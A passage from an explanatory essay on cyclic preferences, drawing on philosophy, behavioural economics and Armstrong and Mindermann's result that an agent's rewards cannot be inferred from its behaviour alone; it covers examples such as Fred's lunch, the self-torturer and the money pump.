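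A change in the animal itself can also make its choices look cyclic. Veit imagines a man at a conference who takes a steak, then goes back for a salad, and then for sliced peaches, with all three available each time. His choices make sense because he was hungrier when he took the steak. The biologists Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik suspect that similar changes explain some reports of irrational animals. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, they start from the idea that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option. Experimenters may unintentionally put animals into different states, according to *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004), a summary of their work.

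The models show that an agent with a single consistent end and no false beliefs can have good reason to choose in a cycle. They don't show that animals have survival or a high rate of food gain as a terminal value. The biologists supplied those ends as standards for measuring a strategy, and a bird may want only to stop being hungry and to avoid hawks.

### Telling a mistake from a wish to win

The foraging explanation doesn't fit the three gambles, because those choices don't affect later ones. But an agent could still make the rule-follower's choices without a mistake. If it wants its gamble to pay more than the one it refused, it should take whichever gamble is more likely to do so. It chooses Y over Z knowing that this costs £2.33 on average, just as someone might knowingly pay £2.33 for a cinema ticket.

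The two agents make identical choices in the original experiment, so an observer has to change the experiment to tell them apart. The table shows what each should do when it has to choose between Y and Z, or already holds Y.

| Change | Agent that wants money | Agent that wants to beat the refused gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that Z pays £2.33 more on average | Switches to Z | Keeps choosing Y |
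| Play 100 rounds and pay the total | Switches to Z | Keeps choosing Y, if it wants to win each round |
| Promise never to draw the refused gamble | Keeps choosing Y | Loses its reason to choose Y |
| Offer, for 10p, to halve the refused gamble's prizes | Declines | May pay |

Correcting the arithmetic distinguishes the agents because only one of them has made an arithmetical assumption. The agent that wants money took Y because it thought the likelier winner would make it richer, and it now knows that this was wrong. The agent that wants to win needs to know only that Y has a two-in-three chance of beating Z, so it can accept everything the experimenter tells it about averages and still take Y.

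Playing many rounds helps the agent that wants money even if nobody explains anything to it. Over 100 rounds, Z's total beats Y's with a probability of about 99%, so the agent will choose Z if it applies its usual shortcut to the totals. X's total will probably beat Y's, and Z's will probably beat X's, so the shortcut now ranks the gambles Z, X, Y, with no cycle. The other agent should keep taking Y if it wants to win individual rounds. But if it wants its total to beat the total it would have got from the refused gamble, it should switch to Z too, and the test won't separate the two agents.

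The other two changes affect only the agent that wants to win. If nobody ever draws the refused gamble, there is nothing to beat, so an agent that wants to win but also has some liking for money should take Z. The agent that wants only money has no reason to care whether anyone draws the refused gamble, so without a correction it keeps making its old mistake. Paying 10p to halve the refused gamble's prizes doesn't increase an agent's own winnings, so an agent that wants only money would lose 10p for nothing. An agent that wants to win doesn't gain much from the offer if it holds Y against Z, because Z's £27 prize would fall to £13.50 and Z would still win as often as before. It gains more if it holds Y against X, because X's top prize would fall from £15 to £7.50 and Y's chance of winning would rise from one in three to certainty.

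These tests show that an agent wants to win, but not that winning is a terminal value. The fund manager wants her portfolio to beat the one she turned down because her bonus depends on it. To find that out, an observer would have to change the bonus and see whether her choices changed.

### Whether caution is an end or a shortcut

A shortcut is harder to tell from an end when nobody knows what procedure the agent follows. In an online discussion of risk aversion, one contributor called it a terminal value. This contributor expected most people to choose saving 50 lives for certain over a 50% chance of saving 100, and to have no explanation except that they value not taking risks. Another contributor replied that one could say the same about almost any cognitive bias, and that risk aversion is a heuristic people use when they lack good intuitions about the long run. On this view, people would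 happily become less cautious wherever doing so demonstrably got them more of the other things they want.

They traced the disagreement to the word "desirable". The first contributor counted an outcome as desirable if people would choose it. The second objected that people often choose things that turn out to be bad for them, and wanted to reserve "terminal value" for irreducible features of the world that directly affect an agent's well-being.

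Their example can't settle the matter, because both options save 50 lives on average. Someone who cared only about the average would be indifferent, and could take the certain 50 without being cautious. A better test would raise the chance of saving 100 to 60%. Anyone who still chose the certain 50 would be giving up ten lives on average, perhaps because the second fifty lives matter less to them than the first. That would be a fact about how they value outcomes, and it belongs in their utility function.

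The first contributor also suggested that a cautious agent might in effect raise every probability to a power greater than one. If the agent squares probabilities, a 50% chance counts as 25%, and the gamble on 100 lives is worth only 25. This adjustment has no obvious place in Yudkowsky's decision system. It doesn't belong in the utility function because it isn't a fact about outcomes, and it isn't a change in belief because the agent doesn't think the chance is 25%. It changes the formula that combines utilities and probabilities, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether the agent would keep the formula after seeing the results.

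Animals may have evolved to be cautious because caution was advantageous. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* describes a model in which risk aversion and risk seeking can become competitive as selection pressures increase. But that wouldn't make caution a shortcut to something else the animals themselves value. A taste for sweet things presumably spread because it led our ancestors to calories, yet people still enjoy chocolate for its own sake.

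Squaring probabilities wouldn't explain the rule-follower's cycle in any case, since it still gives each gamble one fixed number.

### The objection that there is no inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). Their targets were behavioral economists who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. According to the paper, these economists implicitly picture a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and expect that removing the errors the shell introduces would reveal consistent preferences. Infante and his coauthors see no good reason to believe that this inner agent exists.

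Suppose customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is at the front. An economist might say that the display causes mistakes, and that a customer who reasoned properly would reveal whether she really prefers cake or fruit. But a customer with perfect information, attention and self-control may still feel more like having cake when the cake is at the front. She has made no mistake, and there may be no settled preference between cake and fruit for better reasoning to uncover.

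The same could be true of someone choosing among the gambles. If he learned to calculate averages, he would know that Z pays more than Y on average, but he wouldn't necessarily care about that more than about coming out ahead.

A defender of the view can reply that the proof doesn't need a wiser inner agent that knew the answer all along. The agent that wants money has one objective and one bad rule. Taking Y over Z is a mistake because the agent would stop doing it if it learned what it was losing, which an observer can check by telling it. But this reply works only when the correction has a stable effect. If someone goes back and forth after hearing all the facts, or chooses differently depending on how the experimenter presents them, the objection succeeds. The choices are then not mistakes, because the person has no single objective that they fail to serve.

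### The objection that means harden into ends

A more radical objection is that agents may have no fixed ends at all. One critic of the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals compares it to sorting genes into two groups: instrumental genes, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes, which reproduction serves to pass on. The theory seems to work if we label as terminal the genes that evolution hardly ever changes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants. It predicts that other genes will evolve in ways that help pass on the chlorophyll genes, and they do.

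But no gene is really terminal. Some genes evolved early, and later ones had to be compatible with them, so the early genes became hard to replace without breaking everything that depended on them. The critic thinks human values grow in the same way. A child starts with a few wants and finds strategies for satisfying them. The strategies become goals, which give rise to further strategies. To describe the result, we need to know which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, but we don't need to call any of them terminal.

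If this is right, it undermines the idea of a mistake about means, because there may be no fixed end to judge the means by. Someone might start picking likely winners to make money and, after some years, come to care about picking winners for its own sake. At some point during those years, taking Y over Z stops being a mistake, though there may be no particular day when this happens.

Other people in the discussion defended the distinction. One argued, much as the penicillin case suggests, that wanting a means depends on beliefs in a way that wanting an end doesn't. Another pointed out that means often don't become ends. Many people work at a job for years without growing to love it, and many love an activity the first time they try it, with no further purpose in trying it. A third compared goals to the staff of a growing company. Managers hire people to help with a task and usually let them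 go if they stop helping, but some employees become hard to dismiss and come to influence the company's purpose. On that comparison, the distinction is real even though a goal can change from one kind to the other.

The proof by construction also requires the agent's objective to stay the same only while it makes three choices, which might take a minute, and not for life. A miser who first wanted money for what it could buy, and now wants it for its own sake, can still misjudge a gamble and lose £2.33. The doubt matters more for choices made years apart, because if someone's goals have changed in the meantime, the choices can form a cycle even though each was right when the person made it.

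A related worry is that goals may form a network with no fixed ends at the bottom. A woman might want to marry her boyfriend and also want to make him happy. If she learns that marrying him wouldn't make him happier, she may go on wanting both, so neither is merely a means to the other. One could answer that both are then terminal values, which she has to weigh against each other. If her weights stay the same from one choice to the next, each option gets a single total and her choices will be transitive unless she makes a mistake. But she may not have fixed weights.

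## The view that intransitive values can be genuine

Some philosophers think that people with several ends can have genuinely intransitive values. On this view, a cycle can remain even after an observer has described the options properly and corrected all the agent's false beliefs.

### Fred's lunch

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, makes the case with three options. Fred is hungry and goes out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. On the way he remembers a restaurant that sells a plate of spaghetti for $4. He would much rather have the spaghetti, and the extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he heads there instead. Then he thinks of a trattoria that sells saltimbocca, a veal dish he likes even more, for $6. Another $2 hardly matters either, so he prefers the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But when he compares the saltimbocca with the pizza, the difference is $4, which does matter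 to him. He isn't fond enough of saltimbocca to pay that much more, so he goes back to the pizza.

Baumann assigns numbers to these comparisons. Each switch brings a gain or loss in taste and in money, and Fred switches if the total is positive.

| Switch | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
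| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

The taste column adds up to zero, as it would if Fred gave each dish a fixed score for taste. The money column doesn't, because Fred treats a difference of $4 as 799 times as important as a difference of $2. If he treated it as twice as important, the money column would add up to zero too. The three totals would then add up to zero, so they couldn't all be positive, and there would be no cycle.

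Baumann concludes that a person's preferences can cycle without being irrational if the person uses at least two independent criteria and, on at least one of them, the importance of a difference isn't proportional to its size. He thinks most important choices in life meet these conditions. He also describes Kurt, who cares only about the taste of fruit and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Baumann calls Kurt irrational because a single criterion can't explain the cycle.

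One could object that Fred should score each meal separately, counting both taste and price, before comparing them. His preferences then couldn't cycle, because each meal's score would be fixed. Baumann replies that options have no value on their own. On this view, to want something is to prefer having it to not having it, so every valuation is a comparison.

Even if that is right, Fred is a poor example of someone with cyclic terminal values. He presumably wants money for what it buys, and $4 buys what two lots of $2 buy. He may have lost track of his spending, in which case pointing this out might end the cycle. A better example would involve something people care about for its own sake, such as avoiding pain.

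### The self-torturer

The best-known example is from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. In Edward's version, from *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, the settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. The man starts at 0, and each day he can collect £10,000 by moving up one setting. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so he always takes the money. At 1,000 he has £10 million and is in terrible pain, and he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

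He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. It is hard to say which of these preferences he should give up. Every day he is offered £10,000 for something he can't feel, and anyone would understand why he wishes he were back at the start. As in the case of Fred's lunch, differences matter a great deal, but only when they are large.

One reply is that the self-torturer can detect the difference between adjacent settings. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) discusses a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. She can therefore tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three. The self-torturer could do the same by comparing today's setting and tomorrow's with a much lower one. If he found that some steps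 do make the pain worse, he might decide that he had been underestimating the pain they add.

A defender of the self-torturer can answer that a pain is only as bad as it feels, and that two neighboring settings feel the same. But if each setting had a fixed amount of felt pain, and neighboring settings always had equal amounts, then settings 0 and 1,000 would hurt equally. So the defender has to deny that each setting has a fixed amount of felt pain, much as Baumann denies that options have values on their own.

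In The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action III*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum rejects the idea that there must be one last setting at which the man ought to stop, even if he can't tell which it is. He compares it to the thought that someone listening to the radio while baking must have one last moment to stop listening without compromising the baking.

### Trading intensity against duration

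The self-torturer still wants money, which is usually a means. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin constructed cases in which people trade the intensity of pain against its duration, so that both sides of the trade plausibly matter for their own sake. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, quotes one of Rachels's examples, in which a single person has one of these experiences:

- A: 1 year of excruciating agony;
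- B: 100 years of pain slightly less intense than in A;
- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than in B;
- and so on, each a hundred times as long as the one before, down to
- Z: 10⁵⁰ years of pain slightly less intense than the mild pain in Y.

B seems worse than A, because a slight reduction in pain doesn't make up for another 99 years of it. For the same reason, C seems worse than B, and so on to Z. If "worse than" is transitive, Z must be worse than A. But Rachels and Temkin think A is worse than Z, and that a year of agony is worse than any amount of mild pain.

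Temkin explains this by saying that different factors can matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a lot between A and B, where the pains are almost equally intense, but it may matter little or not at all between agony and mild pain. Rachels (1998) uses the related principle that a large enough difference in degree can become a difference in kind. On his view, pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind, although no two neighbors in the series do.

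Baumann does not rely on these arguments. If the relevant factors change from one comparison to the next, critics can object that the change explains why transitivity fails. Fred, by contrast, uses the same two criteria in every comparison. Baumann also doubts that anyone can compare intensity and duration precisely enough for the argument to work.

Other critics try to explain why the series seems to form a circle when it doesn't. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* attributes these intuitions partly to a shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide by another. A and B are almost equally intense, so people look at duration and choose A. If they do this at every step, they ignore small differences in intensity that add up to the difference between agony and mild pain. The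 cycle would then result from a mistake about how bad each experience is.

Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that some pairs of the options may be incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. An agent that can't rank two options may reasonably keep the one it has. Its choices could then look like evidence of a cycle in its values, even though its values only leave some options unranked.

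*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) objects to the argument using combinations of good and bad experiences. Supporters who reason about these combinations as they do about pains must conclude that something good is worse than something that isn't good. The paper takes this to be impossible and rejects the original arguments too. Baumann agrees that nothing bad can be better than something good, so he allows cycles only among options that are all good or all bad. This restriction permits a cycle of pains, but he would still have to explain why the same kind of trade-off is reasonable among pains but unreasonable in a mixed series.

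This dispute is mostly about which experiences are better or worse, and an agent's preferences may not match the answer. Broome holds that "better than" must be transitive because it means having more goodness, just as "taller than" means having more height. Even if he is right, someone could hear all these objections and still have cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and so on to Z, but also Z to A.

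### Several ends in one agent

A cycle can also come from combining ends that are each perfectly consistent. Edward quotes an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines choosing among three apartments:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

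She prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. In each pair, the apartment she prefers is better on two of the three criteria. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same pattern in voting. Three people can each rank X, Y and Z consistently while majorities of them prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Thoma's three criteria are like Condorcet's voters, so an observer could say that she has three consistent ends but no consistent way of combining them.

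The anthropologist Scott Atran concluded that sacred values aren't transitive. Philosophy Talk's *A Puzzle About Sacred Values Part I* recounts his interviews with Islamist militants in Indonesia in the early 2000s, for his book *Talking to the Enemy* (2010). The militants regarded both jihad and the pilgrimage to Mecca as sacred. Atran asked them to choose between three options, two at a time: a suicide bombing, an equally effective bombing that wasn't a suicide attack, and a once-in-a-lifetime pilgrimage. They generally preferred the non-suicide bombing to the suicide bombing, and the pilgrimage to the non-suicide bombing, but they preferred the suicide bombing to the pilgrimage.

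Philosophy Talk suggests that the options may have been misdescribed. Someone who takes three pieces of cake over two, and two over one, may still take one over three to avoid looking greedy, like Sen's guest with the apples. The militants' choices could have a similar explanation. Perhaps choosing a pilgrimage over martyrdom would have seemed like an attempt to save their own lives, while choosing a pilgrimage over a bombing they would survive did not. Philosophy Talk leaves the puzzle open but points out that researchers can test such explanations, for example by asking people about their reasons.

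The cycle may instead come from combining different militants' answers. Philosophy Talk describes what the militants tended to choose, and Condorcet discovered that a group's majority choices can form a cycle even if no member's do. To show that a militant had cyclic values, Atran would need all three answers from the same person.

### The money pump

Many philosophers think cyclic preferences are irrational because they expose people to a money pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J.C.C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a department head charges a job candidate $25 each time he switches between three posts. Mary could do the same to Fred. Suppose he has a ticket that lets him buy the pizza for $2. Mary charges him a penny to swap it for a spaghetti ticket, another to swap that for a saltimbocca ticket,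 and a third to swap that for the original pizza ticket. Fred then has the ticket he started with and three cents less, and Mary can start again.

If Fred knows what Mary is planning, he can work backwards from her last offer. He would accept that offer, because he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. So if he takes the saltimbocca ticket at the second offer, he will end up with the pizza and less money. He would rather keep the spaghetti, so he refuses the second offer. Mary's scheme fails, because he has paid only one penny, for a meal he prefers to the one he started with.

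Gustafsson describes a different pump that works on people who think ahead. Fred again starts with the pizza ticket, but this time Mary makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as he accepts one.

| Offer | If Fred accepts | If Fred refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a penny for nothing | Pizza, less a penny | Hears offer 2 |
| 2. Swap for the saltimbocca ticket | Saltimbocca | Hears offer 3 |
| 3. Swap for the spaghetti ticket | Spaghetti | Pizza |

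Fred would accept the third offer, because he prefers spaghetti to pizza. So at the second offer he is in effect choosing between saltimbocca and spaghetti, and he would take the saltimbocca. That means his choice at the first offer is between the pizza less a penny and the saltimbocca. He prefers the pizza by more than a penny, so he pays. But he could have kept the pizza ticket for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that with a longer series of offers, and preferences that small bonuses don't reverse, someone like Fred could end up paying more than $1,000,000.

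An earlier pump, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, also worked on people who plan ahead, but it relied on a persistent exploiter. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) object that the reasoning behind it assumes the agent would keep trusting its own rationality even after making an irrational choice. Their simpler pump avoids this assumption because, at each step, the choice an agent reaches by working backwards ends the trading, as in Fred's table.

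Baumann replies that a rational person would refuse to deal as soon as she saw what was happening. This reply isn't enough here, because Fred pays precisely because he sees what is happening. If he refuses only the first offer, he expects to end up with the saltimbocca, which he likes less than the pizza minus a penny. To keep the pizza for free, he has to plan to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan at the third, even though he would then rather have the spaghetti. Gustafsson holds that a rational agent's choice should depend only on what it can still get, so an earlier plan gives Fred no reason to refuse the spaghetti. People who think it can be rational to stick to a plan won't accept this assumption.

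Levy criticizes an argument Gustafsson published in 2013, which involves no trading. According to that argument, an agent with cyclic preferences can't be satisfied with any choice when all three options are available. Levy objects that preferences between pairs needn't settle what someone prefers among three. Broome's Maurice, who has cyclic preferences among Rome, mountaineering and staying at home, might happily choose Rome when he can choose any of the three. The agent could also pick at random. This is a good objection to the 2013 argument, but it doesn't directly apply to the pump in the table, because Fred only ever compares two outcomes at a time.

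If the money pump argument succeeds, it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, or at least that they would be costly in some possible situation. It doesn't show that nobody has them. The argument requires Fred to have them, because he accepts each trade only if he really prefers what he gets. Gustafsson is criticizing the structure of preferences, and doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet someone like Mary or that cyclic preferences usually do harm. An observer therefore can't use the money pump to argue that Fred's true values must be transitive. At most, it gives Fred a reason to change his preferences if he can. Baumann doubts that he can, and says that even if the pump reveals some irrationality, Fred isn't to blame for it.

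### Andreou's second standard

If the self-torturer's preferences are genuine, they don't seem to determine when he should stop. Setting 1,000 is clearly a bad place to end up, but that can't be just because he prefers some other setting to it, since the same is true of every setting.

Andreou (2020), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, holds that the case reveals a new dimension of instrumental rationality, the rationality of pursuing one's ends. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, discusses the view as Andreou developed it in her book *Choosing Well* (2023). On this view, people compare options with one another and also sort them into categories such as great, good, poor and terrible. Rationality requires them not to end up in a lower category than they could have reached. The boundaries between categories are vague, so no single step takes the self-torturer from a clearly good setting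 to one that is merely okay. The requirement therefore has to apply to his whole series of choices. He should stop at some point while things are still good, even though he would prefer the next setting.

Thoma agrees that he should sometimes choose against his preferences, but she doubts that he needs categories to know when. He could follow a rule that refers only to preferences and forbids ending up with a "covered" option. One option covers another if he prefers it both to the other and to everything he likes less than the other. In Fred's case, the pizza covers the pizza less a penny, because Fred prefers the pizza both to that and to the saltimbocca, the only thing he likes less than the pizza less a penny. None of the three original meals is covered, so Fred may have any of them. Similarly, a setting with little pain and a fair amount of money should cover setting 1,000.

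The rule works only if the agent applies it to the whole series of trades. Gustafsson points out that someone who applies it separately at each trade can still lose money. By Mary's last offer in the original pump, Fred can no longer keep the pizza without having paid for it, so no available option covers the pizza minus three cents. Andreou and Thoma therefore have to reject Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open should matter.

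Thoma also has a more general reason to doubt that preferences between options are the final standard of rationality. People usually form these preferences near the end of deliberation, after considering what counts for and against each option. The self-torturer starts out wanting less pain and more money, and must form a preference between settings from these attitudes. He can get this wrong, just as Fred would if he preferred the pizza minus a penny to the pizza. Thoma thinks the underlying attitudes are the ultimate standard. Judgments that an option is "good" or "terrible" are also about whole options, so they can be mistaken in the same way.

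If she is right, the self-torturer's terminal values may be less pain and more money, neither of which is cyclic on its own. The cycle appears when he weighs one against the other. To call that weighing a mistake, an observer would still need to know how much pain he will accept for how much money, and that may depend on which two settings he is comparing.

### Whether reflection would remove the inconsistency

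In an online discussion, one contributor argued that only stated preferences can be inconsistent, never real ones. Suppose someone claims to prefer "I have ice cream" to "nobody has ice cream", "everyone has ice cream" to "I have ice cream", and "nobody has ice cream" to "everyone has ice cream". This ranking has no best outcome, and the contributor called it nonsensical. On this account, people who feel torn have consistent values but haven't yet worked out how the considerations on each side add up. Someone might say that killing is never acceptable, then make an exception for self-defense when asked. The contributor thought the question hadn't changed this person's preferences, but had only made her state them more accurately.

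Another contributor replied that reflection had done the opposite, showing them that their preferences broke the independence and continuity axioms of expected utility theory. These axioms concern how an agent ranks gambles. Years of further thought hadn't changed this, and they weren't willing to give up those preferences for the sake of consistency. But they accepted transitivity, and said that having intransitive preferences on reflection would be clearly irrational. Their experience is some evidence that reflection needn't produce a utility function, but it isn't an example of a cycle that survived reflection.

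A third participant objected that the ice cream argument assumes people have well-defined preferences. Someone whose preferences were badly defined might sometimes be unable to decide. One participant conceded that reflection could in theory leave a cycle that nothing resolved, but didn't expect this in practice.

The second contributor asked how much reflection would be enough, and how anyone could verify that a person's real preferences had been consistent all along. If someone still has intransitive preferences after years of thought, and the reply is always that more thought would remove them, then nothing the person says or does could count against the claim that their real preferences are consistent.

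## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate error from aim

On one view, no amount of behaviour can show what an agent wants unless the observer first assumes something about how the agent turns its wants into choices. Suppose the rule-follower switches from Y to Z after a lesson on averages. The natural explanation is that it wanted money all along, but it may have switched to please the experimenter, or the lesson may have given it a new interest in money.

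Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) expressed this view mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does.

### Planners and reward functions

Their model describes an agent with three objects:

- a policy π, which gives the action the agent takes in every state it could be in;
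- a reward function R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and represents what the agent wants;
- a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy.

The planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, and it includes the agent's false beliefs, biases and bad methods. The observer knows the policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that would produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair, for which p(R) = π, compatible with the policy.

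For the three gambles, the states are the three pairwise menus, and the policy is to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The reward function has six numbers, one for each gamble on each menu, so it can give X a different value depending on which gamble the agent refused.

The observer in this model knows the agent's whole policy, which is a generous assumption because the policy covers states the agent may never face. It includes what the agent would do after a lesson on averages, or if it had to play 100 rounds. It also includes what the agent would say if asked what it wanted, since answering is an action. The observer would therefore learn nothing new from further experiments or interviews.

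By Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π for every reward function. The theorem also includes the converse, true by definition, that any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function.

So the rule-follower might love money, hate it or care only about the weather, and have a planner that makes it take X, Y and Z regardless. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it shows that an observer can't use behavior to narrow down what an agent wants without first limiting what its planner could be.

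Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because its ranking stays the same. An agent's behaviour in one setting may also not reveal everything it wants. Someone who has only ever chosen between tea and water hasn't shown what she thinks of coffee. Adding coffee to the menu would show this if she chooses well, but it wouldn't show whether she chooses well.

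The ambiguity matters to anyone who must act on the agent's behalf. Suppose an assistant must choose X or Y for an agent without knowing anything about its planner. If the assistant chooses X, the agent may have given X the lowest possible reward, −1, and Y the highest, 1, in which case the agent loses 2. Tossing a coin reduces the largest possible expected loss to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

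### Four explanations of the same three choices

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs for any policy, which they call degenerate. The first pairs the indifferent planner from the proof with a reward of zero for everything. The second pairs a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The third pairs an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

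For the gambles, the rewards are:

| Menu | Gamble | Indifferent planner | Greedy planner | Anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | X (taken) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| X, Y | Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, Z | Y (taken) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Y, Z | Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X, Z | Z (taken) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| X, Z | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the indifferent planner can't make a mistake, because it wants nothing. If the planner is greedy, the agent wants exactly what it does, so none of its choices are mistakes. This is the extreme case of redescription, since any behavior would count as a success. If the planner is anti-greedy, all three of the agent's choices are mistakes.

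A fourth pair starts from an explanation that people might actually believe and reverses it. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that changes the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R are compatible with the policy, then so are −p and −R, because the two changes of sign cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The agent that wants money picks the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize. Its opposite wants to be paid as little as possible, but picks the gamble *less* likely to pay the smaller prize. It takes X over Y because X pays less than Y only one time in three, which, given its aim, is a reason to refuse X. No rule of that kind would serve its aim worse, and it makes the same three choices as the rule-follower.

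### Why simplicity doesn't help

Hardly anyone would believe that an agent wants to be poor and keeps failing at it, because the explanation seems contrived. When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler pairs doesn't solve the problem. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity, or K.

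Suppose an observer has found the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy. Once a program can produce the policy, a few more lines turn it into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, the extra lines would tell the program to follow the policy whatever the rewards are, and to set all the rewards to zero. If the extra lines have a length of at most c, then:

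K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest, to within c. Reversing a pair takes only two sign changes, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

Watching the agent choose among thousands of gambles wouldn't change this, because a degenerate explanation doesn't have to get longer as the number of choices grows. It can consist of the rule "take the likelier winner", which generates every choice, and the claim that the agent wants nothing.

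These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the explanation that people find reasonable and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which operations like changing a sign or applying a planner to a reward function take only short programs. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

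They also conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favor the wrong answer. Their arguments for this are informal. One is that a reasonable account of a person has to include many details of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person who hears a new argument, so a program that reproduced one particular set of judgments would need information that isn't in the policy. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years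 without finding one.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Theorem, given a reasonable language |
| The opposite pair is about as simple as the original | Theorem, given a reasonable language |
| Reasonable explanations of people are more complex than degenerate ones | Conjecture |

The conjecture is about people. It may well be false of the invented agent, because the description "wants money and picks the likelier winner" is hardly longer than the agent's rule. Even if the conjecture is also false of people, simplicity can't distinguish someone who wants money from someone who wants to get rid of it.

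Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate pairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves them among the simplest. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs, because each has one trivial part, but it would still allow mixtures, such as an agent with the indifferent planner on half of the menus and the greedy planner on the other half.

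### Repairing a cycle

An observer seems able to learn more from a cycle than from behaviour in general. If the agent ranks the three gambles, at least one of its choices must have gone against that ranking, and the observer could look for the smallest correction that makes the choices consistent.

The online writer niplav develops one such method in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. The method represents each option as a point and each preference as an arrow from the preferred option to the other. It searches for the consistent set of arrows that differs from the original by the fewest additions and removals. Reversing an arrow counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.

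For the rule-follower's cycle, reversing any one of the three choices is enough:

| Choice reversed | Resulting ranking | Who might have this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | Y, Z, X | Someone moderately cautious about money |
| Y over Z | Z, X, Y | Someone who wants the highest average |
| Z over X | X, Y, Z | Someone who needs £15 but could make do with £10 |

All three repairs are the same size, so the method can't identify which choice was the mistake. Each ranking is also plausible. An agent that values every doubling of a prize equally ranks Y first and ties X with Z, and a slightly less cautious one ranks Z above X. If the person who needs £15 assigns a value of 1 to a prize of £15 or more, 0.6 to £10, and 0 to £5 or less, then X is worth 0.67 on average, Y 0.6 and Z 0.33.

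Reversing as few choices as possible to remove a cycle can also fail to recover the agent's real ranking. In the opposite cycle, the one most common among Butler and Pogrebna's students, reversing one choice gives X, Z, Y; Y, X, Z; or Z, Y, X. A student who wanted the highest average prize would rank the options Z, X, Y. That student would have made two mistakes to produce this cycle, so reversing one choice cannot recover the ranking.

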